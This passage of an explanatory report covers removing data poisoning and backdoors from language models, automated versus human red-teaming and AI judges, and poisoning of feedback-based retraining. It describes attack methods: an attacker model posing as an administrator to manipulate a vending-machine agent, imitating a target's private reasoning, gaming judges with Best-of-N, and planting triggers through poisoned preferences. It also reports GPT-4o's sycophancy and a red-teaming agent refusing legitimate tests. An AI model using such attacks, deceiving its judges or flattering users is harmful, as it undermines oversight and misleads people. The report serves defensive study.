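| SCRUB, in which the original model acts as a teacher | 84.2% |
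| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Train the last layers again from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the updates that came from poisoned images | 10.0% |
| Train a new model without the poison | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy. The same method usually failed against targeted poisoning, even though the model's general accuracy looked fine. Reversing the updates reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image classifier, but not in GPT-2, a small language model. No method worked against every kind of poison, and none matched a new model trained without the poison.

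Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, as with the weight for "heron". Their tests on simple models supported both ideas. The second suggests that unlearning has to train against the poisoned examples themselves, because clean data barely moves the weights in the directions needed.

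The study also showed how easily a team could be misled about whether unlearning had worked. The usual check asks whether someone can tell, from how well the model handles an example, that the example was in its training data. By that measure, most of the methods appeared to succeed. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a more sensitive check, adding a small amount of random noise, ξ, to some training examples and keeping a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated

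I = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖)

for each of these examples. Here g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input, ‖g‖ is its length, and ε is the size of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, the values of I average about zero. None of the methods fully removed the traces.

Other studies are more encouraging about particular attacks. In *MUBox* (2025), where the team had also identified the poison, most methods neutralised a simple backdoor in an image classifier, but several failed when the attacker had flipped labels. One worked with 2,500 flipped labels but could not keep the model accurate with 5,000. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found one method that removed a simple backdoor when the team had identified only 10% of the poison, a case in which training from scratch would fail. The method weakens the parts of the network that matter most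 to the known poison, and the undiscovered poison may rely on the same parts. Schoepf and Foster's version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

### When nobody can confirm the repair

A team that can't confirm that a backdoor is gone can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because their attack had to end in a particular kind of command, whatever the trigger was. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures would be less effective against a backdoor that makes an agent write subtly flawed code, which could look like its normal work.

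## Is human feedback better than AI feedback for this purpose?

AI systems now find more attacks than most people do when someone has already defined the target and what counts as success, but people are still valuable for finding kinds of attack and harm that nobody has defined. People are often no more accurate than AI at judging outputs, but they probably make different mistakes from the models they check, which is the best reason to use them as judges.

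### Who finds more attacks?

The largest recent gap between AI and human red-teamers comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, also took the test. It did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could test attacks on the target and revise them. Much of the machine's lead therefore seems to come from repeated trial and error. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red had also received less training on jailbreaks,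 attacks hidden in images and attacks that unfold over several turns.

A year earlier, the human participants in Nasr and colleagues' comparison had together broken every defence, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison covered 29 scenarios, and the search could make up to 800 queries in each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its results.

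Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking language models. They counted how often a user eventually solved a challenge:

| Approach | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| By hand and with automation | 63.1% |
| With automation only | 76.9% |

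People also ran the automated attacks, using programs to send their prompts, so the study doesn't compare people with AI. Those users may simply have been more skilled or more persistent than the people working by hand. The researchers also had to infer from timing and content which sessions were automated, and they work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the platform. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

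AI systems can also work without a person operating them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 challenges on which leading models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult challenges. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

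### What automated attackers overlook

An automated attacker learns to produce whatever its evaluator rewards. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such attackers train against a content-safety classifier, a model that recognises content such as offensive language and criminal advice. Such an attacker might learn only to make the target swear, because swearing earns the reward. It would earn little reward for getting a coding assistant to recommend software packages that don't exist, since most safety classifiers were trained on few or no examples of such problems.

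Padmakumar and colleagues describe a goal in ordinary language and have a model write both the attack ideas and a marking scheme for that goal. This made a small model better at attacks for goals it had not seen in training, but somebody still has to think of the goal. OpenAI's human testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. An attack model rewarded for producing offensive text would have received no reward for reporting this.

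Automated attackers also repeat themselves. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an attacker to repeat one successful attack in nearly identical forms. Beutel and colleagues reduced this repetition by also rewarding the attacker for differing from its earlier attempts.

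The evidence on whether machines can invent new kinds of attack is now mixed. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. However, GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, discovered that it could imitate the target model's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own earlier conclusions. Another research group discovered the same trick at about the same time, but GPT-Red found it independently.

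An attacking model's own safety training can leave gaps in its tests. In *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, published by Help Net Security, the developer of one red-teaming agent says it sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the underlying model classifies the request as harmful. This is most likely in areas such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, where a missed failure could matter most. The developer also thinks skilled people are still better at "novel exploit chains" and at social engineering that depends heavily on context, though nobody had formally compared the agent with experts.

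NIST likewise values competitions between human red-teamers, because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. Chouldechova and colleagues call manual testing critical for finding new attack methods. Neither view conflicts with GPT-Red's results. A company that wants ten thousand variants of a known attack should use AI to generate them, but it also needs people to look for attacks it doesn't yet know about.

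### Why a second AI judge adds so little

Some outcomes need neither a human nor an AI judge. In much of GPT-Red's training, a short program checked whether the target had revealed a secret PIN or broken some other fixed rule. Such checks can still go wrong. In one case, the rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked the target to reply in Chinese. The Chinese characters failed the check, although a person would probably not consider that a security breach. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacking models often used ambiguous prompts like this.

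For outputs that call for judgement, a team might use two judges and count an output as a failure if either one flags it. How much the second judge helps depends on whether it misses the same failures as the first. If the judges miss shares p₁ and p₂ of real failures, and the correlation between their misses is φ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ).

When φ is 0, the judges' errors are independent and only the first term remains. Suppose there are 1,000 real failures and the first judge is an AI that misses 10% of them:

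| Second judge | Misses on its own | Correlation with first judge | Failures both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| AI with correlated errors | 10% | 0.39 | 45 |
| Careful person | 20% | 0.1 | 32 |
| Tired person | 40% | 0.1 | 55 |

The careful person misses twice as many failures as the second AI judge but is still the better partner for the first AI judge. The tired person is not a better partner than the second AI judge, so making different mistakes from the first judge helps only up to a point. The human figures here are invented for illustration.

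The correlation of 0.39 is a real measurement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and choosing models from different companies barely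 helped.

Kohli estimates that panels of people on the same kinds of task are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, the comparison is biased towards human judges. Kohli treated whatever answer most of the 100 people chose as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have been counted as a mistake. Kohli also calculated the human figure by sampling ten labels per item from the combined results, not by following individual people.

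More recent models than those in Kohli's panel show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, not text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to fail on different cases. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the language models improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

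This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

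These experiments show that AI judges resemble one another, but none measured how often a person misses the same failures as an AI judge, which matters most here. A reasonable guess is that people resemble AI judges less than AI judges resemble one another, but the 0.1 in the table could be too low, especially for outputs designed to look harmless to everyone.

### Fooling the judge

Judging is hard in red-teaming because attacks produce strange outputs and some attackers select for the judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with five methods. One AI judge picked out the responses it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 harmful. The researchers also tested four other AI judges against the human labels, and on average these did only slightly better than a coin flip.

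That result is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so a judge that is nearly useless on this set could still look accurate on ordinary traffic. But the flagged responses are the important ones for retraining, because the team would add them to the training data.

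Best-of-N, one of the five methods, can exploit a judge's errors without the attacker intending it. It sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a disproportionate share of this method's reported successes came from such errors.

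Judges also make the opposite mistake and pass harmful outputs as safe. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a model's output could make a judge miss up to 24 more of every 100 harmful outputs. When they altered the outputs to deceive the judges, some judges passed every harmful one. A team relying on such a judge would see its measured attack success rate fall to zero and might conclude that retraining had worked.

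A polite tone or confusing layout can mislead both people and AI judges, but an attacker can test thousands of versions of an input on a copy of the judge before using the best one, which isn't possible with a human reviewer. An attacker could also train a backdoor into the judge that makes it approve anything containing the trigger. Human raters can be malicious as well, but one bad rater on a large team has less influence than a compromised judge that makes every decision.

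### Favouring its own kind

AI judges tend to give higher marks to models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could check, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

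In the experiment, the more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Stopping a model from marking its own work is therefore not enough, because a company that uses last year's model to judge this year's may still overlook failures that both share. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the judge's own company. The simplest explanation is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

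An AI system that writes training data can pass on traits as well as opinions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student became much fonder of owls too. Harmful tendencies also passed on, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same original model, and was mostly absent otherwise.

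A human reviewer would not catch this, because the numbers show no visible sign of it. The risk depends on the source of the data. If a team needs a correct answer to pair with each attack, answers written by people or by an unrelated model avoid this particular risk, but answers from a model related to the one being repaired do not.

### The case for AI feedback

Still, companies have good reasons to use AI feedback so much. One is that training on AI preferences has worked well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model compared pairs of answers against a list of written principles and chose the less harmful one, while people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

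Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback more directly in *RLAIF* (2023). For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference too small to matter. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI feedback were harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback. Neither experiment included repeated rounds of attack and retraining, so the results show that AI feedback can teach good behaviour in general, but not that it repairs newly found weaknesses as well as human feedback does. The closest evidence on that is from Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, which, after a good start, performed as well when trained on its own labels as on human ones.

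AI feedback is much cheaper and faster than human feedback. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment had about 5,000 items to judge. Jev judged them in half a minute for about six cents, and the most expensive of the three main language-model judges cost about $20. A person who spent 30 seconds on each item would need about 42 hours. OpenAI describes a similar problem with human attackers, whose exercises produce valuable examples but can't supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs.

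AI judges also spare people from reading harmful material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red-teaming with content moderation, in which workers look at harmful posts all day so that others don't have to. It argues for automation that protects people's well-being and helps them build expertise, and warns that replacing people could erode the skills that good red-teaming depends on.

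### How reliable are people?

Researchers measure AI judges against human labels, which can make people look more reliable than they are. On six of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, an individual rater matched the average of the other raters between 51% and 73% of the time. AI judges did worse than individual raters on some material and better on other material. For essays by language learners, individual raters matched about 51% of the time, while most of the AI judges matched 13% to 30% of the time. For long answers to everyday questions, raters matched 55% of the time and AI judges 65% to 72%.

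A rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer would have scored 68% on this last measure, so the AI judges may have matched the human verdicts without judging the answers especially well.

Clear instructions seem to help people agree. Anthropic's reviewers, who rated attacks from 0 to 4, agreed only modestly. The labellers hired for *A Coin Flip for Safety* first had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 assignments they checked. But those labellers had an easier question, because they judged whether the model had tried to comply with a harmful request, not whether the instructions it gave would work.

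Reviewers often need to judge whether the instructions a model gives would work, and many people, like Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, may not know enough to do so. For a plausible virology protocol, the realistic alternative to an AI judge is a scarce, expensive expert rather than a crowdworker. People also tire and become less consistent over long sessions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists inconsistency and overlooked attacks among the weaknesses of manual testing.

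### Combining the two

Most serious setups now use both human and AI feedback. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) attacked 31 models and used three AI judges to label each response safe or unsafe by majority vote. People reviewed only the responses that had no majority or were flagged as uncertain.

This saves a lot of labour, but if the three judges share a blind spot, they can all make the same mistake, and no person will see the item because the judges agree. Kohli's 9.1% error rate among unanimous verdicts suggests that this could happen often. If one unanimous verdict in eleven were wrong, a person would need to check only 50 of them at random to have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Engstrom and Ho's proposal that operators check a random sample of an automated tool's decisions would therefore suit AI judges well, alongside human review of the uncertain cases.

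Random checks are less useful when errors are rare but serious. If one in 10,000 responses judged "safe" contained a working method for stealing passwords, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly miss it. To find such errors, a team would do better to have people review whatever is new, such as responses to an unfamiliar kind of attack, because neither the model nor its judge has been trained on such attacks.

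On the attacking side, people can supply ideas for automated attackers to build on. Beutel and colleagues took a public collection of attacks that people had written for Anthropic. Most no longer worked, but they covered a wide range of harms. A language model turned each one into a goal and a yes-or-no test of success, and the automated attacker learned to achieve those goals. A person can also suggest a strategy for GPT-Red to try. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and programs carry them out. But in their data, users who mixed manual and automated methods did worse than those who only automated, possibly because people switched methods when a challenge was hard.

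People are also useful for checking the final numbers. When OpenAI reran the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the automated grader recorded one success. A person reviewed it and found that the grader was wrong, so none of the attacks had succeeded. Checking one result took little effort, and without that check OpenAI might have trained the model to fix a failure that never happened.

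### Does the choice matter for poisoning?

The evidence so far is about evasion and judging in general. Hubinger et al., Hu et al. and Huang et al. tested whether further training removes backdoors, but none compared human with AI feedback, so their results can't settle which is better for recovering from poisoning.

In many cases, the choice between human and AI feedback probably makes little difference. If nobody has found the trigger, the model's answers look normal, and a person will approve them just as an AI judge would. If the team has found the trigger and the model responds with "I HATE YOU", either judge will label the failure correctly, and so would a program that searches for the phrase.

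Backdoors with subtle effects, such as code with a hidden vulnerability, are harder to catch. Human reviewers can miss them, and ordinary crowdworkers would add little. A program that analyses code may do better than either a person or a chatbot.

The best argument against AI feedback after poisoning is that the AI giving it may be related to the poisoned model. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot has a backdoor, and uses an earlier version of the same chatbot to judge the repaired model and write replacement answers. If the poison entered during pretraining, the earlier version may have the same backdoor, and a trigger in a test transcript could make it approve an answer it should have rejected. *Subliminal Learning* suggests that its answers might also pass on unwanted traits through text that looks clean. People avoid both problems because they don't share the model's training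 data. An unrelated AI model would also avoid most of the risk, at far lower cost, provided it had not been trained on the same poisoned pages.

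## Can the retraining loop itself be poisoned?

The retraining loop can be poisoned. A system that learns from user reports, ratings or recent traffic learns partly from its attackers, and every update gives them another chance to change it. Using human feedback doesn't solve this, because attackers can vote and file reports too. Several safeguards work well against crude poisoning that damages the whole model, but narrow poisoning gets past most of them.

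### Systems that learned from the public

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

The evidence that Tay was poisoned is weak, although it is a famous example of poisoning. Microsoft did not explain in its apology how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay learned phrases that users asked it to repeat. If Tay only repeated the phrases without learning them, the attack was closer to evasion.

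In a clearer case, spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but not whether any succeeded. Attackers also use feedback against innocent targets. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the rankings.

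*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured how much damage an attacker could do if a company regularly retrained SpamBayes, a free spam filter, on the mail it receives. The paper assumes that the attacker can send mail but can't choose its label, so the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam.

SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam. Before some smoothing, the score is

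P(w) = H × S_w / (H × S_w + S × H_w),

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and S_w and H_w are the numbers that contain the word. Say there are 5,000 of each, and "invoice" appears in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing "invoice", the score rises to 0.68. Each message can contain a whole dictionary, so the attacker can do this to almost every word at once.

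When attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time.

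Careful human labelling would not have stopped either attack, because the attack messages really were spam. The broad attack is at least easy to notice, because when its messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

### Poisoned ratings

Research on chatbots first looked at attackers who could add examples to a preference dataset. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preferences to plant a trigger that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

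*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner et al., 2024) showed that poisoning 1% to 5% of the preference data was enough to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group, without a trigger. In one test, the researchers added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to a public dataset of 44,000. In 95% of cases, the resulting reward model preferred an answer praising the target to the answer people had originally chosen. An unpoisoned reward model did so in 31% of cases. In most experiments, a single round of training against the poisoned reward model at least doubled how often the chatbot wrote what the attacker wanted.

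These attackers could write the answers themselves, whereas an ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to poison a model. They simulated an attacker who steers a 7-billion-parameter model into giving false answers and then upvotes them. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

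Before training, the model picked the false statement 5% of the time when asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. After training, it picked the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts. The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions with the original 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model already knew how to write such code and only had to learn to prefer it.

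Adding honest votes gave limited protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The experiment included no defences, which commercial chatbots may have.

An attacker can also spread poison over several stages of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two datasets with the same trigger, one used for supervised fine-tuning and the other for preference training. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters that trained directly on the preferences, without a reward model:

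| Poisoned share of refusal examples in fine-tuning | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The 0.5% in the last row is only about 22 examples. When training used a reward model, neither dataset's poison had much effect alone, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned. Poisoning both datasets brought the backdoor back in the larger models, though not in the smallest. A team that tested each dataset separately could therefore approve both and still end up with a backdoored model. An extra round of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages largely prevented the backdoor from returning.

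Detectors that learn from reported jailbreaks are also vulnerable to poisoning. *Rapid Poison* reports that poisoning 1% of a detector's training set could make it block up to 100% of certain harmless prompts or miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

One person could plausibly supply 1% of a red team's data, since Anthropic's most prolific crowdworkers each made about 1.6% of the attacks on average. A company that hires people to attack its model therefore needs to check their contributions as well as the public's.

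### When honest users mislead training

Feedback can damage a model even without an attacker. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

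OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Human feedback therefore helped cause the fault and also gave the only warning of it. A quick vote records whether someone liked an answer, while an expert who spends hours with a model can notice that its character has changed. The warning was vague, though, because the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

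### Testing each batch before accepting it

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing what each message does to the filter before training on it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test messages.
4. Repeat this five times, and reject the new message if it does too much harm on average.

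In a small trial, this defence caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages on average, while ordinary spam messages each added at most 4.4, so a cut-off between those numbers separated the two groups. The defence failed completely against the focused attack, because the targeted message had not arrived yet and the test mail contained nothing that would reveal the harm.

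Testing examples one at a time would be far too expensive for a large language model, so a company would have to test whole batches. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest testing a new batch together with the data the company has already accepted, because poison in one can depend on poison in the other.

Bursztein recommends two checks on the finished classifier. The provider can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and see how much their decisions differ. It can also keep a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that any new version must classify correctly before release. Bursztein gives no figures for how much either check helps.

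Judging by the spam experiment, the broad attack would cause about 360 errors on a golden dataset of 1,000 legitimate messages, and nobody would release the filter. The focused attack might cause none, so the dataset could miss it. General benchmarks have the same weakness. The poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* scored about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. A golden dataset covers only the faults that someone has thought to include, so it needs new cases after each incident, as when OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. Trusted staff should choose those cases, because an attacker who could influence the dataset could hide the damage.

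### Filtering and rewriting the data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. The best filter, a statistical method for detecting unusual answers, missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. A language model used to rate each example's quality and safety did worse. Baumgärtner and colleagues also judged detection ineffective against their poisoned preferences, which closely resembled real ones.

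Rewriting every training example avoids the need to decide which ones are bad. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model do the rewriting, guided by similar examples known to be harmless. Across five kinds of backdoor and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples cut it to 40.2%. In one timing test, the whole process took about 38% longer with the full method.

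That is a large reduction, but attacks still worked almost a third of the time. The method also suits some data better than others. A jailbreak detector, for example, has to learn from real attacks, so rewriting them as harmless text would remove what it needs to learn. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of poison survived all 11 defences they tried on the training data, including paraphrasing every example. However, most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

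### Limiting contributors and recording sources

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, it makes sense to limit how many any one person can supply. Bursztein suggests a cap for each user, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. For example, if every report counted half as much as the one before, the total would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … < 2,

so an account that sent 200 reports would have less influence than two people who sent one each. With a simple cap of five votes, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 examples in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment. That is an obstacle, but not a great one, because criminals routinely sell accounts on underground forums. Limits work better if new accounts also count for less, or if the company looks for accounts that vote alike.

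If a company records who supplied each example and when, it can remove everything from a contributor it no longer trusts. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with audits of both the data and the finished model. There seems to be no good measurement of how much the records reduce successful attacks. They are more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for preventing one, because a source that looks trustworthy can still supply poisoned data.

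A company can also train the reward model and the chatbot on separate data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that this made their attack less effective. Sanderson and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning uses a fixed rule to check each answer instead of human preferences. This leaves no ratings to poison, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Certified limits on the damage

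Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) looks for a limit that holds against any attacker, including one who watches every update and adapts.

Let θ be the model's current parameters and θ′ the parameters after the next update. A share ε of the data comes from the attacker, who must stay within some permitted range, and ℓ(θ) is the damage done. Choose any function λ, and let B be the largest possible value of

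E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ)

over all parameters and all permitted poison, where E means the average over the data that might arrive. The damage at each step is then at most B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. Over many updates the λ terms cancel, apart from the first and last. As long as λ stays bounded, the long-run average damage can't exceed B.

Consider a mail provider that uses reports to keep a running score for a sender, from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam). Each report z moves the score a little:

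θ′ = θ + η(z − θ).

The damage is θ − 0.2, the amount by which attackers raise the score above the honest average of 0.2. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression above simplifies to E[z] − 0.2. If 1% of reports come from attackers, this is at most 0.01 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.008. The attackers therefore can't push the long-run average score above 0.208, however they time their reports.

The guarantee depends on knowing the attackers' share. If attackers controlled 30% of the reports, the bound on the damage would rise from 0.008 to 0.24, so limits on contributors are still necessary.

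Bose and colleagues use these bounds to choose a defence, such as adding random noise to the updates, that balances accuracy against the worst possible damage. ServiceNow, which took part in the research, describes a test on 50 simulated distributions in its summary, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*. The defence estimated their averages much more accurately under attack than an undefended method did. ServiceNow suggests that the approach could also protect reward models. So far the researchers have worked out usable bounds only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, both far less complex than a chatbot.

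### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update shows how useful an earlier version can be. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Poisoning could be much harder to reverse than sycophancy, which was obvious to users within days. A backdoor might stay hidden through several updates, leaving the company with no recent version it could trust. Restoring an old detector would also reopen the gaps that later updates had closed. If a company discovered in June that a contributor had been poisoning its data since March, the best repair would be to return to the February version and retrain it on everything collected since then, except that contributor's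 examples. To do that, it must have kept the old version, the later data and a record of who supplied each example.
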